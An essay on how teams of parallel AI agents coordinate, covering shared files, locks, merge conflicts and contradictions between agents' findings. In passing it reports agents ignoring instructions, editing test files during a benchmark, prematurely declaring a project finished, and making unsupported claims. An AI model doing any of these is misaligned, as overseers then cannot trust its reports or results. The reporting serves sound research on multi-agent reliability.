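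A forklift driver would probably have questioned such instructions, because the driver knew what the factory was trying to achieve and had heard about the rush order. Lin's agents had much less context. Lin also found that a list of specific tasks made agents neglect whatever was not on it. It is therefore better to explain the intent of a large task in detail, state firm limits such as "no partial implementations", and give step-by-step instructions only for information unavailable to the model, such as how to run the project's tests.

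These are one developer's observations, made without a controlled comparison, and some of them suggest the opposite. The agents were told to build the browser from scratch but still used some existing software libraries. Lin treats this as an oversight in the instructions, which did not yet list the forbidden libraries, but the agents could equally have disregarded an instruction. The same text can also evidently be a workable script for one model and a harmful one for another. In a later experiment, Lin had to drop GPT-5.6 Sol because it was more sensitive to literal and emphasised wording than the other models and went into "runaway spirals".

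Agents also use documents as maps. A file that describes how a codebase is organised or which approaches have failed helps an agent find its way without prescribing the next step.

Schmidt stressed that a script does not cause anyone's actions, since a worker can always pocket the card. Software, however, can block an action that breaks the protocol, a possibility Schmidt's distinction doesn't cover. This matters for agents because an enforced rule still holds when an agent forgets it.

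### From blackboards to version control

Programmers gave software agents shared artifacts long before language models existed. In Hearsay-II, a speech recognition system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s, separate programs specialised in sounds, words or grammar. They communicated only through a shared artifact, a data structure called a blackboard, where they read and wrote guesses. When one program posted a likely word, another could check whether it fitted into a phrase. A scheduler enforced much of the protocol by deciding which program would act next.

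Human programmers have relied on version control, software that stores every version of every file. Grinter's *Using a Configuration Management Tool to Coordinate Software Development* (1995) is a study of a 14-person group that built such a tool and used it for its own work. In early tools, a developer checked out a file to change it, and nobody else could check it out until the developer returned it. This prevented conflicts but slowed everyone down, so later tools let several people check out the same file and combine their changes afterwards.

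The group's tool displayed each file's history as a line of boxes, each showing the version, who had worked on it and whether it was still checked out. Developers looked at this before starting. If a colleague had the file checked out, they often asked the colleague to include the change they needed, or worked on something else. If the change was too complicated or urgent for that, they went ahead, and the tool warned them that they were creating a parallel version. When two people had changed the same lines, the tool could only display the differences, and the two sat down at one terminal to explain what each had been trying to do.

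The mechanism therefore reduced the need for talk but did not eliminate it. It also helped early, before anyone had written conflicting code. Most of the parallel agents in ParallACT had no comparable view and usually learned too late what their partner was doing.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) describes 16 agents working on one program for two weeks. They had to write a C compiler from scratch, without internet access, that could compile Linux. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000. There was no orchestrator, and the agents could not message one another.

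The agents coordinated through files. To claim a task, an agent created a text file named after it, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", in a folder called "current_tasks", and submitted the file to the project's shared copy in Git, a version control system. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only the first claim, and the second agent had to pick another task. When an agent finished, it merged its work into the shared copy and deleted the file. A new session then started with an empty context, so Carlini told agents to keep extensive notes on the project's status for the next session.

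Carlini also adapted other artifacts to their readers. The test program printed only a few lines, to avoid filling an agent's context, and wrote the details to a log. Each error went on a single line with its cause, so an agent could find it with a simple search. Schmidt similarly observed that a box to tick beside each step of a checklist helps users keep their place.

Claiming tasks worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. In that respect, the common field of work resembled airline seats. Claiming stopped working when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because this amounted to a single task and left them no separate tasks to claim. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

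Carlini solved this by dividing the work differently. GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the kernel's files, and the new compiler compiled the rest, which were chosen at random. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay in the new compiler's files, and the agent could narrow it down by giving some of them back to GCC. Agents with different selections found different bugs, so they could work in parallel again. They also had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, the method is to test files in pairs when neither half of a failing group fails alone.

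The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines of code and could build a working Linux for three types of processor, though on one of them it still used GCC for an early stage of booting. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, a compiler expert, was generally impressed with it. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. The task files could not prevent this because they recorded who was doing what but not whether the results were compatible. Carlini added automatic tests with stricter enforcement, which helped, but new changes kept breaking things as the compiler neared the limits of what the model could do.

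### Why Cursor's locks failed

Cursor's first team of agents used a similar idea with much worse results. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin explains that agents of equal status shared one file, where they checked what others were doing, claimed tasks and updated their progress. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as one to three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting. More detailed instructions did not help.

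Differences between the two designs probably explain much of this. Carlini's agents created a separate file for each task, so agents claiming different tasks did not hold each other up. Git rejected a conflicting claim whether or not the agent understood the rule. Cursor's agents all needed the same file, and the protocol worked only if each of them followed every step. But the two teams also used different models and worked on different programs, and nobody has compared the two kinds of lock directly.

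Lin then removed the locks and had the system reject a change if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still made little progress. They picked small, safe changes, and none took on the difficult parts of the browser. Agents could claim tasks in the shared file but had no reason to claim hard ones. At S4000, by contrast, the spec-team assigned each bug to someone.

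Lin's next versions assigned responsibility. In the first, a planner wrote a complete plan, a lead agent handed out the tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. Each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan could not change when an agent discovered a problem. Lin then merged planning and leading into one agent, which had so many duties that it sometimes stopped for no apparent reason or declared the project finished.

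The final design used planners that wrote no code. A planner could pass part of its area to another planner, and workers took individual tasks without contact with one another. When a worker finished, it wrote a single report on what it had done, where it had departed from the task and any concerns. The system delivered this report to the planner that had requested the work, which, like the recipient of an S4000 form, was responsible for acting on it. The system ran for a week without human intervention, at up to about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour, and produced a browser of more than a million lines. Lin did not intend the browser for outside use and expected imperfections in the code.

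The improvement came from better models as well as better coordination. Cursor told Fortune (2026) that models had become smarter and could stay coherent for much longer than in earlier experiments with large teams.

### Design documents that a compiler checks

Later in 2026 Cursor compared this system with a newer one, as Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Lin gave both systems the 835-page manual for SQLite, a widely used database, and had them write the database from scratch without its source code, its tests or the internet. Each system ran with the same four combinations of models. After four hours the new system passed between 73 and 85 percent of a hidden test set, while the old one passed between 11 and 77 percent. Lin's figures on merge conflicts and packages of code come from the runs with one model, Grok 4.5.

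| Grok 4.5 | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | paused before 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Merge conflicts | more than 70,000 | fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

Three of the old system's 54 packages handled SQL, the database query language, because planners that didn't know about one another had each designed their own. The new instructions required planners to make design decisions themselves and never to leave the same question to two groups of agents. Agents also recorded their decisions in shared design documents. Code that depended on a decision had to include a reference to the document, which the compiler checked. If two planners recorded contradictory decisions, a reconciler merged the documents, and the result reached all the dependent code through these references.

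This comes close to what Schmidt and Simone wanted from linked mechanisms. In the S4000 project, someone had to remember to update the bug forms when the schedule changed. Here, a change to the document reaches the code through the compiler, even if no agent remembers which files depend on it.

Another rule in the new system allowed an agent to make a focused change outside its own task if it left a comment explaining why. Agents had tended to leave the core of the program alone even when it needed changing, which Lin attributes to their having learned from codebases where people were in charge. Unlike the forklift drivers, who needed no permission to pocket a card, these agents apparently needed permission to make such changes. When a change stopped other agents' code from compiling, each agent that ran into the error found the comment and updated its own part.

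How much the documents contributed is unclear, because the new system also had its own version control software, several kinds of review agent, neutral agents to settle merge conflicts and a way to split files that had grown too large. Lin added all of these before the comparison and suspects the reviews were a major reason for the quality of the results. The old system's best run, at 77 percent, also beat the new system's worst.

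### Notes for the agents that come next

Cursor's newer system also gave agents a folder called the Field Guide, which they wrote and maintained themselves. Every agent received the folder's index page when it started work. The only restriction was a line limit, which forced agents to choose what was worth keeping. Lin advises recording surprises, because a model should already know what was in its training. Lin calls the results promising but reports no separate test of the guide.

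*Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026) provides a template for a shared wiki that agents maintain for a research group. The template instructs agents to add and amend pages but never to delete them. Each log entry names the person responsible and the agent that person used. Before saving a page, an agent must check that every figure comes from real output and that it has reported failures honestly.

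In one project, two researchers used such a wiki to develop a program that answered questions about companies from their websites. One of them noticed that an answer cited "prior knowledge", meaning the model had not taken it from the page. The researcher then checked the saved records of two earlier experiments, which had each reported answers to all 20 questions. Only 14 answers in one and 12 in the other were supported by evidence. After a correction to the program, both experiments reached 18. If agents had kept the wiki tidy by overwriting old results, they might have erased the records needed for this check.

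But a complete history takes up more and more of an agent's context. Lin found that agents working for long periods stayed on course better if they frequently rewrote their working notes instead of adding to them. A team could keep both a short guide that every agent reads and a full record that an agent or a person searches when something looks wrong. Saboia Moreira and Sweet designed their wiki for agents from several companies to share, but when they wrote, only Claude Code was using it in the project meant to test this.

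## Putting the parts back together

Shared documents and locks can help keep parts compatible, but somebody still has to combine the parts. Grinter called this work recomposition and treated it as a form of articulation work. Grinter found that software companies do it all the time, because developers assemble the product many times to test their changes before they assemble it once for the customer. The short formula for articulation work puts this step last, which makes it look as if a team does it only once, after everyone has finished.

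The study covered three companies. Tool Corp. had fewer than 20 developers and about a million lines of code, Computer Corp. had 700 developers and about 10 million lines, and Flow Corp. employed more than 1,000 people and made office software. Most of the evidence comes from Tool Corp., where Grinter spent three months and conducted over 100 interviews, compared with 20 at the other two companies combined.

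### Modules, subsystems and other companies

Some recomposition happens within a small team working on a few modules. When two developers change the same module at the same time, a tool can merge their versions if the changes are unrelated. Otherwise, the developers may have to work together to merge them. One developer saw difficult merges as a sign that the module was doing too much and perhaps needed splitting. Trouble recombining parts can therefore reveal a mistake in how the team divided them.

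Developers also had to fit their work to earlier versions of the same module. Before changing it, they tried to find out why a colleague had written it that way and what other problems the colleague had considered. Often the colleague had left the company. If the history was too hard to trace, some developers made the change anyway and hoped nothing would break. An agent that starts with an empty context is always in a similar position. The overwriting in ParallACT suggests that the edit history alone may not help it.

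A single new feature often requires changes to several modules, and these changes are together called a change set. They usually have to enter the program together, because it will probably fail to build with only some of them. The developers involved met to plan the changes, and one of them kept track of progress and told the build manager when the set was complete.

The build manager assembled the modules into a subsystem that the team could test. The manager had to know which change sets were in progress, which modules had to be compiled before others, and how the modules depended on one another when the program ran. Knowing these runtime dependencies was most useful for finding out why a build had failed. Build managers therefore tried to stay in close contact with everyone on the team. *BulkPR-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, gives agents a similar job. They receive a queue of pull requests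 (proposed changes to a shared program) and have to work out how the requests affect one another, which to accept, and in what order.

Timing was a particular problem for developers adapting a product to a new type of computer, who worked on a private copy of the program. If they added their code to the main version too early, it was unstable and likely to break the build, but if they waited too long, the main version had changed so much that their code no longer fitted. Some dealt with this by copying the main version more often as the merge date approached. The parallel agents in ParallACT had no chance to adjust in this way, because their separate copies came together only at the end.

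The software also had to work with other companies' products. When a new version of an operating system came out, Tool Corp. had to decide whether enough customers would upgrade to justify adapting its product. One developer at Computer Corp. had to compare each new version of a supplier's code with the old one and merge the changes into the company's own code. Companies wanted compatible products without giving away their secrets, so managers and lawyers had to settle how much each side would reveal.

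### Why a technical dependency becomes a relation between people

When two modules that depend on each other have different owners, each owner needs to know what the other is changing, for as long as both modules keep changing. Grinter found that modules diverged when the relationships between their owners lapsed. At Computer Corp., some teams found out who depended on their code by broadcasting messages and waiting for replies. When an owner moved to another project, the dependency remained, but the other team might no longer know whom to ask. The company was therefore introducing a system that labelled code with the name of a team instead of a person.

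Modules that hide their design decisions from one another, as Parnas recommended, need fewer of these relationships. But the original plan is a poor guide to which relationships will matter later, because the code and the staff change.

An agent team can leave a dependency without an owner from the start. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents rebuild whole programs, including an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and assigned each of the nine standard libraries to a subagent. Every module had an owner, but two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, and no agent provided it. A single agent passed 76 tests that the team failed, and 69 of them needed that access. Each arrangement ran only once, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens.

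### Parts that pass alone and fail together

In the Lua case, something was visibly missing, but two complete and correct changes can also fail when combined, as in ParallACT. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that keeps prices in a database. Agent A adds a cache that stores looked-up prices so that the service doesn't have to query the database for them again. A also changes the existing update function to clear an item's cached price whenever the price changes. Meanwhile, agent B, which can't see A's work, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database.

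Both changes work on their own, and Git merges them without a conflict. Then a customer looks up an item that costs 100, and the cache stores that price. Someone uses B's function to reduce the price to 80. The next customer still sees 100, because B's function updated the database but not the cache.

A's change introduced a rule that any code that updates a price must also clear the cache. B broke the rule without knowing it existed. Git couldn't detect this because it compares only text. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes textual conflicts, which Git can detect, from build conflicts, where the merged program won't compile, and semantic conflicts, such as this price error, where the program compiles but behaves wrongly.

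Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called STALE to measure such failures. They run the same tests on each change alone and on the merged program, and count the tests that fail only after merging:

Δ = |F(merged) \ (F(A) ∪ F(B))|

F(A) is the set of tests that fail with A's change alone, F(B) is the set that fail with B's alone, and F(merged) is the set that fail with both. If tests 3 and 7 fail after merging but test 7 already failed with B's change alone, Δ is 1. Δ counts tests rather than faults, so one fault that three tests detect gives a Δ of 3.

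The separate changes and the merged program must be run on the same tests. At first, Xia and colleagues tested each change only on its own task and the merged program on both tasks. If B's change alone broke one of A's tests, the failure appeared only after merging and looked like interference. Some agents had also edited the test files. After they corrected both problems, Xia and colleagues found that nearly all the apparent interference in real projects disappeared.

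The synthetic tier, one of three in the benchmark, adds four small helper functions to Django. An agent writes code that calls them while a script changes up to four of them by renaming them, requiring an extra input or changing the type of result they return. On average, 2.50 tests failed only after merging. When the agent received a message of about 130 tokens describing the finished change, the average fell to 0.04.

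The second tier uses 417 pairs of changes that Django's developers had reviewed and accepted. Agents separately wrote their own versions of both changes in each pair. Only one of 834 runs showed interference, and in that run a single test failed.

For the third tier, the researchers constructed tasks around 12 existing Django functions. One of these, phone2numeric, turns the letters in a phone number into digits. A script renamed it while GPT-5.5 wrote a function that removed spaces and hyphens from a number and then called phone2numeric by its old name. The changes merged cleanly, but the program failed because the old name no longer existed. Across all the constructed tasks, 105 of 108 runs (97 percent) showed interference. With a message describing the finished change, 89 of 108 runs (82 percent) succeeded. Some of the others failed because the agent edited the changed function itself,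 which produced an ordinary merge conflict.

These messages were much more useful than most of those in ParallACT, but a template generated them from a finished change, so they were accurate and complete. Agents working at the same time can usually describe only their plans or unfinished code.

### Why one rate is near zero and the other near 100 percent

The accepted Django changes had already been through development and review, so people had probably removed most of the incompatibilities. In one pair, the first change only added to the inputs of a function that the second change called, so existing calls still worked. Xia and colleagues also excluded pairs whose original changes conflicted as text, about 36 percent of the candidates in one batch.

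The measure may have missed some interference. A run could count only if each agent's change passed its own tests, and the researchers don't report how many of the 834 runs met this condition. The tests also came from the separate changes, so they might not cover how the two changes behave together. For example, a price service could pass every test of its cache and its bulk updates and still show the wrong price.

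The constructed tasks have the opposite bias, because the script always broke a function that the agent had to use. The 97 percent rate mainly shows that agents can't allow for a change they don't know about. Neither rate is an estimate of how often parallel agents interfere with each other in ordinary work. To estimate that, researchers would need records of agents' changes from before anyone reviewed or repaired them.

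Pull requests on GitHub provide partial evidence of how often agents' changes conflict textually. Xu and colleagues took one pair of agents' pull requests from each project, both open at the same time, and tried to merge them. Conflicts occurred in 19.8 percent of the 601 pairs from the same kind of agent and in 41.7 percent of the 115 pairs from different kinds.

In a later, more cautious paper, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, the same three researchers (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) compared both kinds of pair within 60 projects. The gap narrowed to 28 versus 43 percent, which could be due to chance (p = 0.078). In 79 of the 167 conflicts, the two pull requests had not edited any of the same files. The branches had usually started from different versions of the project, so merging them also brought in other people's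 changes. Some of the 19.8 percent may therefore come from outdated copies and have little to do with the two agents' tasks.

### How conflicts add up

Even a low rate of conflict becomes a problem when there are many parts, because the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2 for n parts, grows much faster than the number of parts. If each pair independently has a 2 percent chance of conflict, the chance that a job has no conflict is 0.98 raised to the number of pairs.

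| Parts | Pairs | Chance of no conflict | Average number of conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 120 | 0.09 | 2.40 |

Conflicts go from rare in a team of two to almost certain in a team of sixteen. At the 19.8 percent conflict rate from GitHub, even four parts would merge without a conflict only about 27 percent of the time.

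Real conflicts are not independent. If one part changes a function that many others call, several conflicts may appear together. At the same average rate, more jobs will then have no conflicts and more will have many. The calculation also considers only pairs, but three parts can fail together even when each pair works.

A good division reduces the number of pairs that can conflict. If the sixteen parts form four groups of four, and parts in different groups cannot affect each other, only 24 pairs can conflict and the chance of no conflict rises from 0.09 to 0.62. Fewer, larger parts also leave fewer pairs, but each pair may then be more likely to conflict. *AgenticFlict* (2026), a large study of agents' pull requests, found that conflicts became more common as the requests grew.

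Merging the parts one at a time, with tests after each, makes conflicts easier to trace, though it does not prevent them. If the program worked before the ninth part was merged and fails afterward, the fault probably involves that part. The regular integration periods under a platform master at S4000 had a similar benefit. Subramanian and colleagues report that a textual merge on a local copy takes a median of 0.02 seconds, and they advise checking every pair where merging is that fast. A clean textual merge can still contain build and semantic conflicts, which take longer to find.

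The tests also have to cover the right cases. Lyu and colleagues examined 15 occasions on which a team broke its program by editing code that many features shared, usually by adding a check that rejected valid inputs. On 14 occasions, an agent ran its own tests afterwards, but none of them used an input that the program now rejected. In one run, the main agent was rebuilding a compiler and added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break, which meant rejecting every line that imports another file. The agent then ran 27 tests, but all of them used one-line programs. The researchers recommend testing with new inputs after integration instead of repeating the stored ones.

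### Findings with no test to fail

People who write a document together also have to fit its parts together. Grinter cites a study of the International Monetary Fund by Richard Harper and Abigail Sellen, in which staff checked with colleagues that their sections of a document fitted together. If two research agents' findings contradict each other, no program will crash to reveal the contradiction.

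Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, measured how often agents notice such contradictions. They used 11 tasks in which agents review a company's documents and report on legal and financial warning signs. The researchers planted 73 contradictions by changing numbers in some of the documents, so that two documents might give different revenue for the same year. A good report would point out these contradictions.

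In one arrangement, a single agent did all the work. In another, a lead agent had to divide the documents among workers and could not read them itself. In the third, the lead could delegate, read the documents or do both. Three models ran each arrangement twice, with similar spending.

| | One agent | Lead must delegate | Lead may delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both figures | 50.2% | 68.7% | 62.8% |
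| Both figures reached the agent in charge | 50.2% | 24.4% | 54.8% |
| Report pointed out the contradiction | 16.2% | 13.2% | 24.2% |

When delegation was compulsory, the team read more but noticed fewer contradictions. Of the contradictions for which workers had collectively read both figures, they passed on both in only 35 percent. A worker that sees only one revenue figure has no particular reason to report it, because the figure looks wrong only next to the other one. As with the price cache, the combined result can be wrong even when each agent does its own part correctly.

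Teams did better when the same worker happened to read both figures. They then pointed out 34 percent of the contradictions, compared with 23 percent for a single agent on the same cases. When different workers read the two figures, teams pointed out 10 percent and the single agent 19 percent. When both figures reached the lead, the lead noticed 72 percent of the contradictions if one worker had supplied both figures, but only 17 percent if they came from separate workers, though there were just 35 cases of the second kind.

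Letting the lead choose produced the best results, but delegation can't explain all of the improvement. Two of the models used workers in fewer than half of their runs, and their workers almost never reported both figures. The third, Claude Haiku 5.5, delegated every time and found 30 percent of the contradictions, compared with 16 percent when it worked alone. In this arrangement, workers' documents could overlap and the lead could check the originals. Both probably help, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

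### What gets lost on the way to the report

Summaries can also lose the link between a claim and its source. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15 percent of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, summaries that combined several documents had mistakes in 62 percent of the sampled sentences. These mistakes included missing or incomplete citations as well as unsupported claims.

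AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in 31 percent of its sentences, compared with 71 percent for the agents that sent it notes. But many of the mistakes in the notes never reached the final reports, and the orchestrator introduced 85 percent of the errors that appeared there. About 70 percent of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and the rest were claims that its material did not support.

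Hirsch and colleagues then gave the orchestrator short extracts from the sources instead of other agents' notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent, and report quality hardly changed. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information worked about as well. The standard errors were three to four points, so chance may explain some of the improvement.

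Summaries also cause problems when several agents each attempt the whole task and another agent combines their results. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining eight attempts. The table shows each method's average score across three models. BrowseComp questions have short factual answers, while the other two tests require long responses.

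| Method | BrowseComp | HealthBench-Hard | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 39.3 | 10.4 | 39.3 |
| Majority vote | 46.9 | not possible | not possible |
| Combine final answers | 61.8 | 21.3 | 41.0 |
| Combine summaries of the work | 62.4 | 15.8 | 36.5 |
| Search the full records | 63.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |

For short answers, the last three methods performed about equally well. For long responses, combining summaries did worse than combining the finished responses, and on ResearchRubrics it did worse than a single attempt. Lee and colleagues attribute this to lost detail and coherence. Their preferred method gives the combining agent all eight final answers and lets it search the full records for evidence. This added 5.7 percent to the cost of the attempts, compared with 41 percent for writing summaries. For long responses, writing a new answer from several attempts did much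 better than choosing one, because different attempts had different strengths.

### When agents disagree

Where voting is possible, it works best if agents make different mistakes. If three agents are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right 78 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70 percent when they always make the same mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that shared training can lead many agents to the same wrong answer.

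Voting can also override the agent best placed to know. In a case from *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), an agent acting as a radiologist correctly saw enlarged ventricles in an image, while agents acting as a cardiologist and an internist called them normal. The agent combining their answers noted the disagreement and acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant, but sided with the majority. In another case, all three agents gave the same wrong answer, so there was no disagreement to prompt a second look.

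The combining agent can weigh evidence instead of counting answers, but it may still choose badly. *PARSER* (2026) describes a lead agent that had to name the husband of Princess Elene of Georgia. One subagent correctly identified her as the daughter of the Georgian king Heraclius II. But the lead accepted another finding that gave a short, direct answer, Prince Nicholas of Greece and Denmark, even though he did not fit that identification.

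*Explore Before Committing* (2026) describes a more demanding procedure. The combining agent checks whether each answer meets every condition in the question, how direct and reliable its support is, and where the evidence conflicts. If it can't decide between the answers, it writes more precise hypotheses and sends agents to search again.

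## Renegotiating the plan when something goes wrong

Agents make a small change to the plan when they cannot settle a question and search again. They make larger changes when a tool breaks, a part of the task turns out to be impossible, or two parts rest on contradictory assumptions. Strauss thought articulation was easiest to see at such moments, when people have to rearrange the work openly. They can handle a minor problem by "making do" and sort out the arrangements later. But if they need new resources, a new division of labour or different supervision, articulation becomes "painfully explicit" to some of them.

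### How a routine case becomes a mess

Strauss placed projects on two scales, from routine to non-routine and from simple to complex. A project is routine if experienced people have followed the same path many times, with stable resources and known remedies for the likely problems. A project is complex if it involves many kinds of work and workers, a complicated division of labour or several goals. A hip replacement is complex but routine. The first human-powered flight across the English Channel was new but fairly simple to organise, while landing a person on the moon was both new and very complex.

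A project can move along both scales while it is under way. Suppose a patient develops complications after a simple operation. The physicians try another drug, which has side effects, so they add a drug for those, order more tests and call in specialists. Each remedy brings in more people and creates more dependencies, which makes the next remedy harder to coordinate. The staff lose their tempers and begin to disagree about the treatment itself. Strauss and his colleagues called this a "cumulative mess".

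People restore order by negotiating, persuading, teaching, manipulating and coercing. They may offer something in exchange for help, convince a superior that a new approach is feasible, or keep part of the plan to themselves. Strauss's most extreme case is the German general defending Berlin in 1945. The high command withheld troops and information, so the general kept tight control over subordinates and hid much of what he was doing from headquarters. He lost the city but achieved a private goal of holding out as long as possible with the least damage to Berlin and its civilians. People who repair a plan may therefore be serving a different goal from the official one.

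Gerson and Star argued in *Analyzing Due Process in the Workplace* (1986) that disruptions also arise because every description of a job is incomplete and people in different positions describe the same job in incompatible ways. A surgeon may consider a patient ready to leave while the ward staff know that nobody at home can change the dressings. Such conflicts surface during the work, and someone then has to find a compromise that lets it continue, at least locally and temporarily. Gerson and Star used the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's term "due process" to mean gathering and weighing conflicting views before anyone acts on one of them.

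Agents can skip renegotiation even when they talk a great deal. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a forecasting case in which agents criticised one another's answers, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

### A duty to tell the others

AI researchers of the 1990s approached the same problem through logic. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, imagined two drivers in a convoy, with A leading until B knows the way home. If each driver merely intends to do their part as long as the other does, nothing stops A from driving off without a word when he realises that he doesn't know where B lives. The arrangement can also fail when neither driver has given up. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on, and B may foresee this and be afraid to stop.

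Levesque and colleagues therefore defined a stronger bond, the joint persistent goal. Agents x and y have such a goal p, for a reason q, if three conditions hold:

1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want p to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never be true or that q no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has p at least as a weak goal.

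An agent has p as a weak goal if it still wants p, or if it has privately concluded that p is true or impossible and wants to make that mutually known. A driver who discovers that the convoy has succeeded or cannot succeed must therefore tell the other before leaving. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) develops the same theory. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list success, impossibility and irrelevance as things the team must be able to communicate. The convoy would become irrelevant if, for example, B decided to spend the night elsewhere.

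The duty to tell also lets each agent keep working when it is unsure what the other is doing, because it can expect to hear if its effort has become pointless. But the theory assumes that the agents can always reach mutual belief eventually. It is also of little use to suspicious partners, because the definition no longer holds if one party doubts the other's goals, even if the other party thinks they are committed.

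The rule makes a driver speak up but does not specify how to find a new route. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) covers more of this with a theory of SharedPlans. In its main example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner, with Kate making the appetizer, Dan the lasagna, and both of them the dessert. They can start with a partial plan, in which Kate has chosen mushroom puffs but has no recipe yet, and fill in the rest as they go.

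A SharedPlan requires agreement on a recipe for the whole job, a plan for each part, and intentions about other people's parts. The recipe may be incomplete. Dan intends to make the lasagna and also intends that Kate be able to make the appetizer. The second intention gives him a reason to leave Kate the pan she needs, tell her about delays and help if she gets stuck. If Kate finds that she can't make the appetizer, the plan becomes less complete again, and the two may have to revise the recipe. This is closer to Suchman's view of plans as resources than to a fixed program.

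Grosz and Kraus meant their theory as a specification for designers, not a description of how people behave. Assigning several copies of a language model to one job does not give them the intentions the theory specifies, so a developer has to write the corresponding duties into the agents' instructions or enforce them in software.

### When an agent cannot do its part as assigned

Suppose three agents are preparing a report on a company's foreign sales in March, with amounts in euros. Agent A has to download daily exchange rates from a particular website, B writes the program that converts the sales, and C writes the commentary. Five minutes in, A finds that the website publishes only monthly averages.

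Without a rule about such discoveries, A may try to help by entering the March average for all 31 days. The file has the right format, so B's program runs. C sees that the rate never changed and wrongly writes that currency movements had no effect on sales during the month, and no test detects the error.

With a rule, A tells the others at once that the website has no daily rates. B carries on, since the program will work with rates from anywhere, and C leaves the paragraph on currency movements for later. Only the source of the rates is now undecided. The agents can look for another website or ask the user whether monthly averages will do. They should not decide to use monthly averages themselves, because that would change what the report can show.

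Joint persistent goals would require A to speak up if the agents have committed themselves to the plan as assigned, because that plan has become impossible. If they have committed themselves only to producing a sales report in euros, the goal is still possible and A can keep quiet without breaking the rule. A SharedPlan gives A a better reason to speak, because A also intends that C succeed. Instructions to agents should therefore mention the assigned part as well as the final goal, and require an agent to report even when it has found a substitute.

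Sending every such report to everyone would be a mistake. If n agents each spend r minutes reading a message, and not knowing about the problem would waste L minutes of their work, the message saves time only if the chance that the problem affects them is greater than n × r / L. With two readers, one minute each and 50 minutes of work at risk, that chance must be above 4 percent. With 100 readers, it would have to be above 200 percent, which is impossible, so reading the message would take more time than it could save. A large team needs a record of who depends on what, or an orchestrator that tracks this, so that A can tell only C and whoever chose the website.

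### How agent teams fail in practice

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures of popular agent teams using grounded theory, a method Barney Glaser and Strauss set out in 1967. Researchers start reading their material without fixed categories, then form and revise categories until further reading adds nothing new. There were six expert annotators, and those who independently labelled the same records agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A language model, whose agreement with human labels had a kappa of 0.77, then used the 14 resulting types of failure to label 1,642 records.

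| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | repeating steps, not knowing when to stop, disobeying the task |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | acting against their own reasoning, drifting off the task, not asking for clarification |
| Checking the result | 24% | wrong checks, missing or partial checks, stopping too early |

Many of these failures, such as repeating a step, could also happen to a single agent. The three types closest to a breakdown of articulation are failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information. Together they make up just under a tenth of the total. That may be an underestimate, because a message an agent failed to send is harder to spot in a record than a repeated step.

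In a case similar to the exchange-rate example, a supervisor agent asked a phone agent to log in to an account. The phone agent could see that the username had to be a phone number, but it never told the supervisor, which had supplied something else. The supervisor didn't ask what was wrong. After several failed attempts, it gave up on the task, which either agent could have saved with a one-sentence message.

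Cemri and colleagues studied teams that ran on models such as GPT-4o, so their percentages probably do not describe the teams of late 2026. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, used newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. Each agent worked in its own container with private files and could reach the others only by message. The researchers found 20 types of failure. They relied heavily on automated tagging, with people checking the important cases, and make no claims about how often each type occurs.

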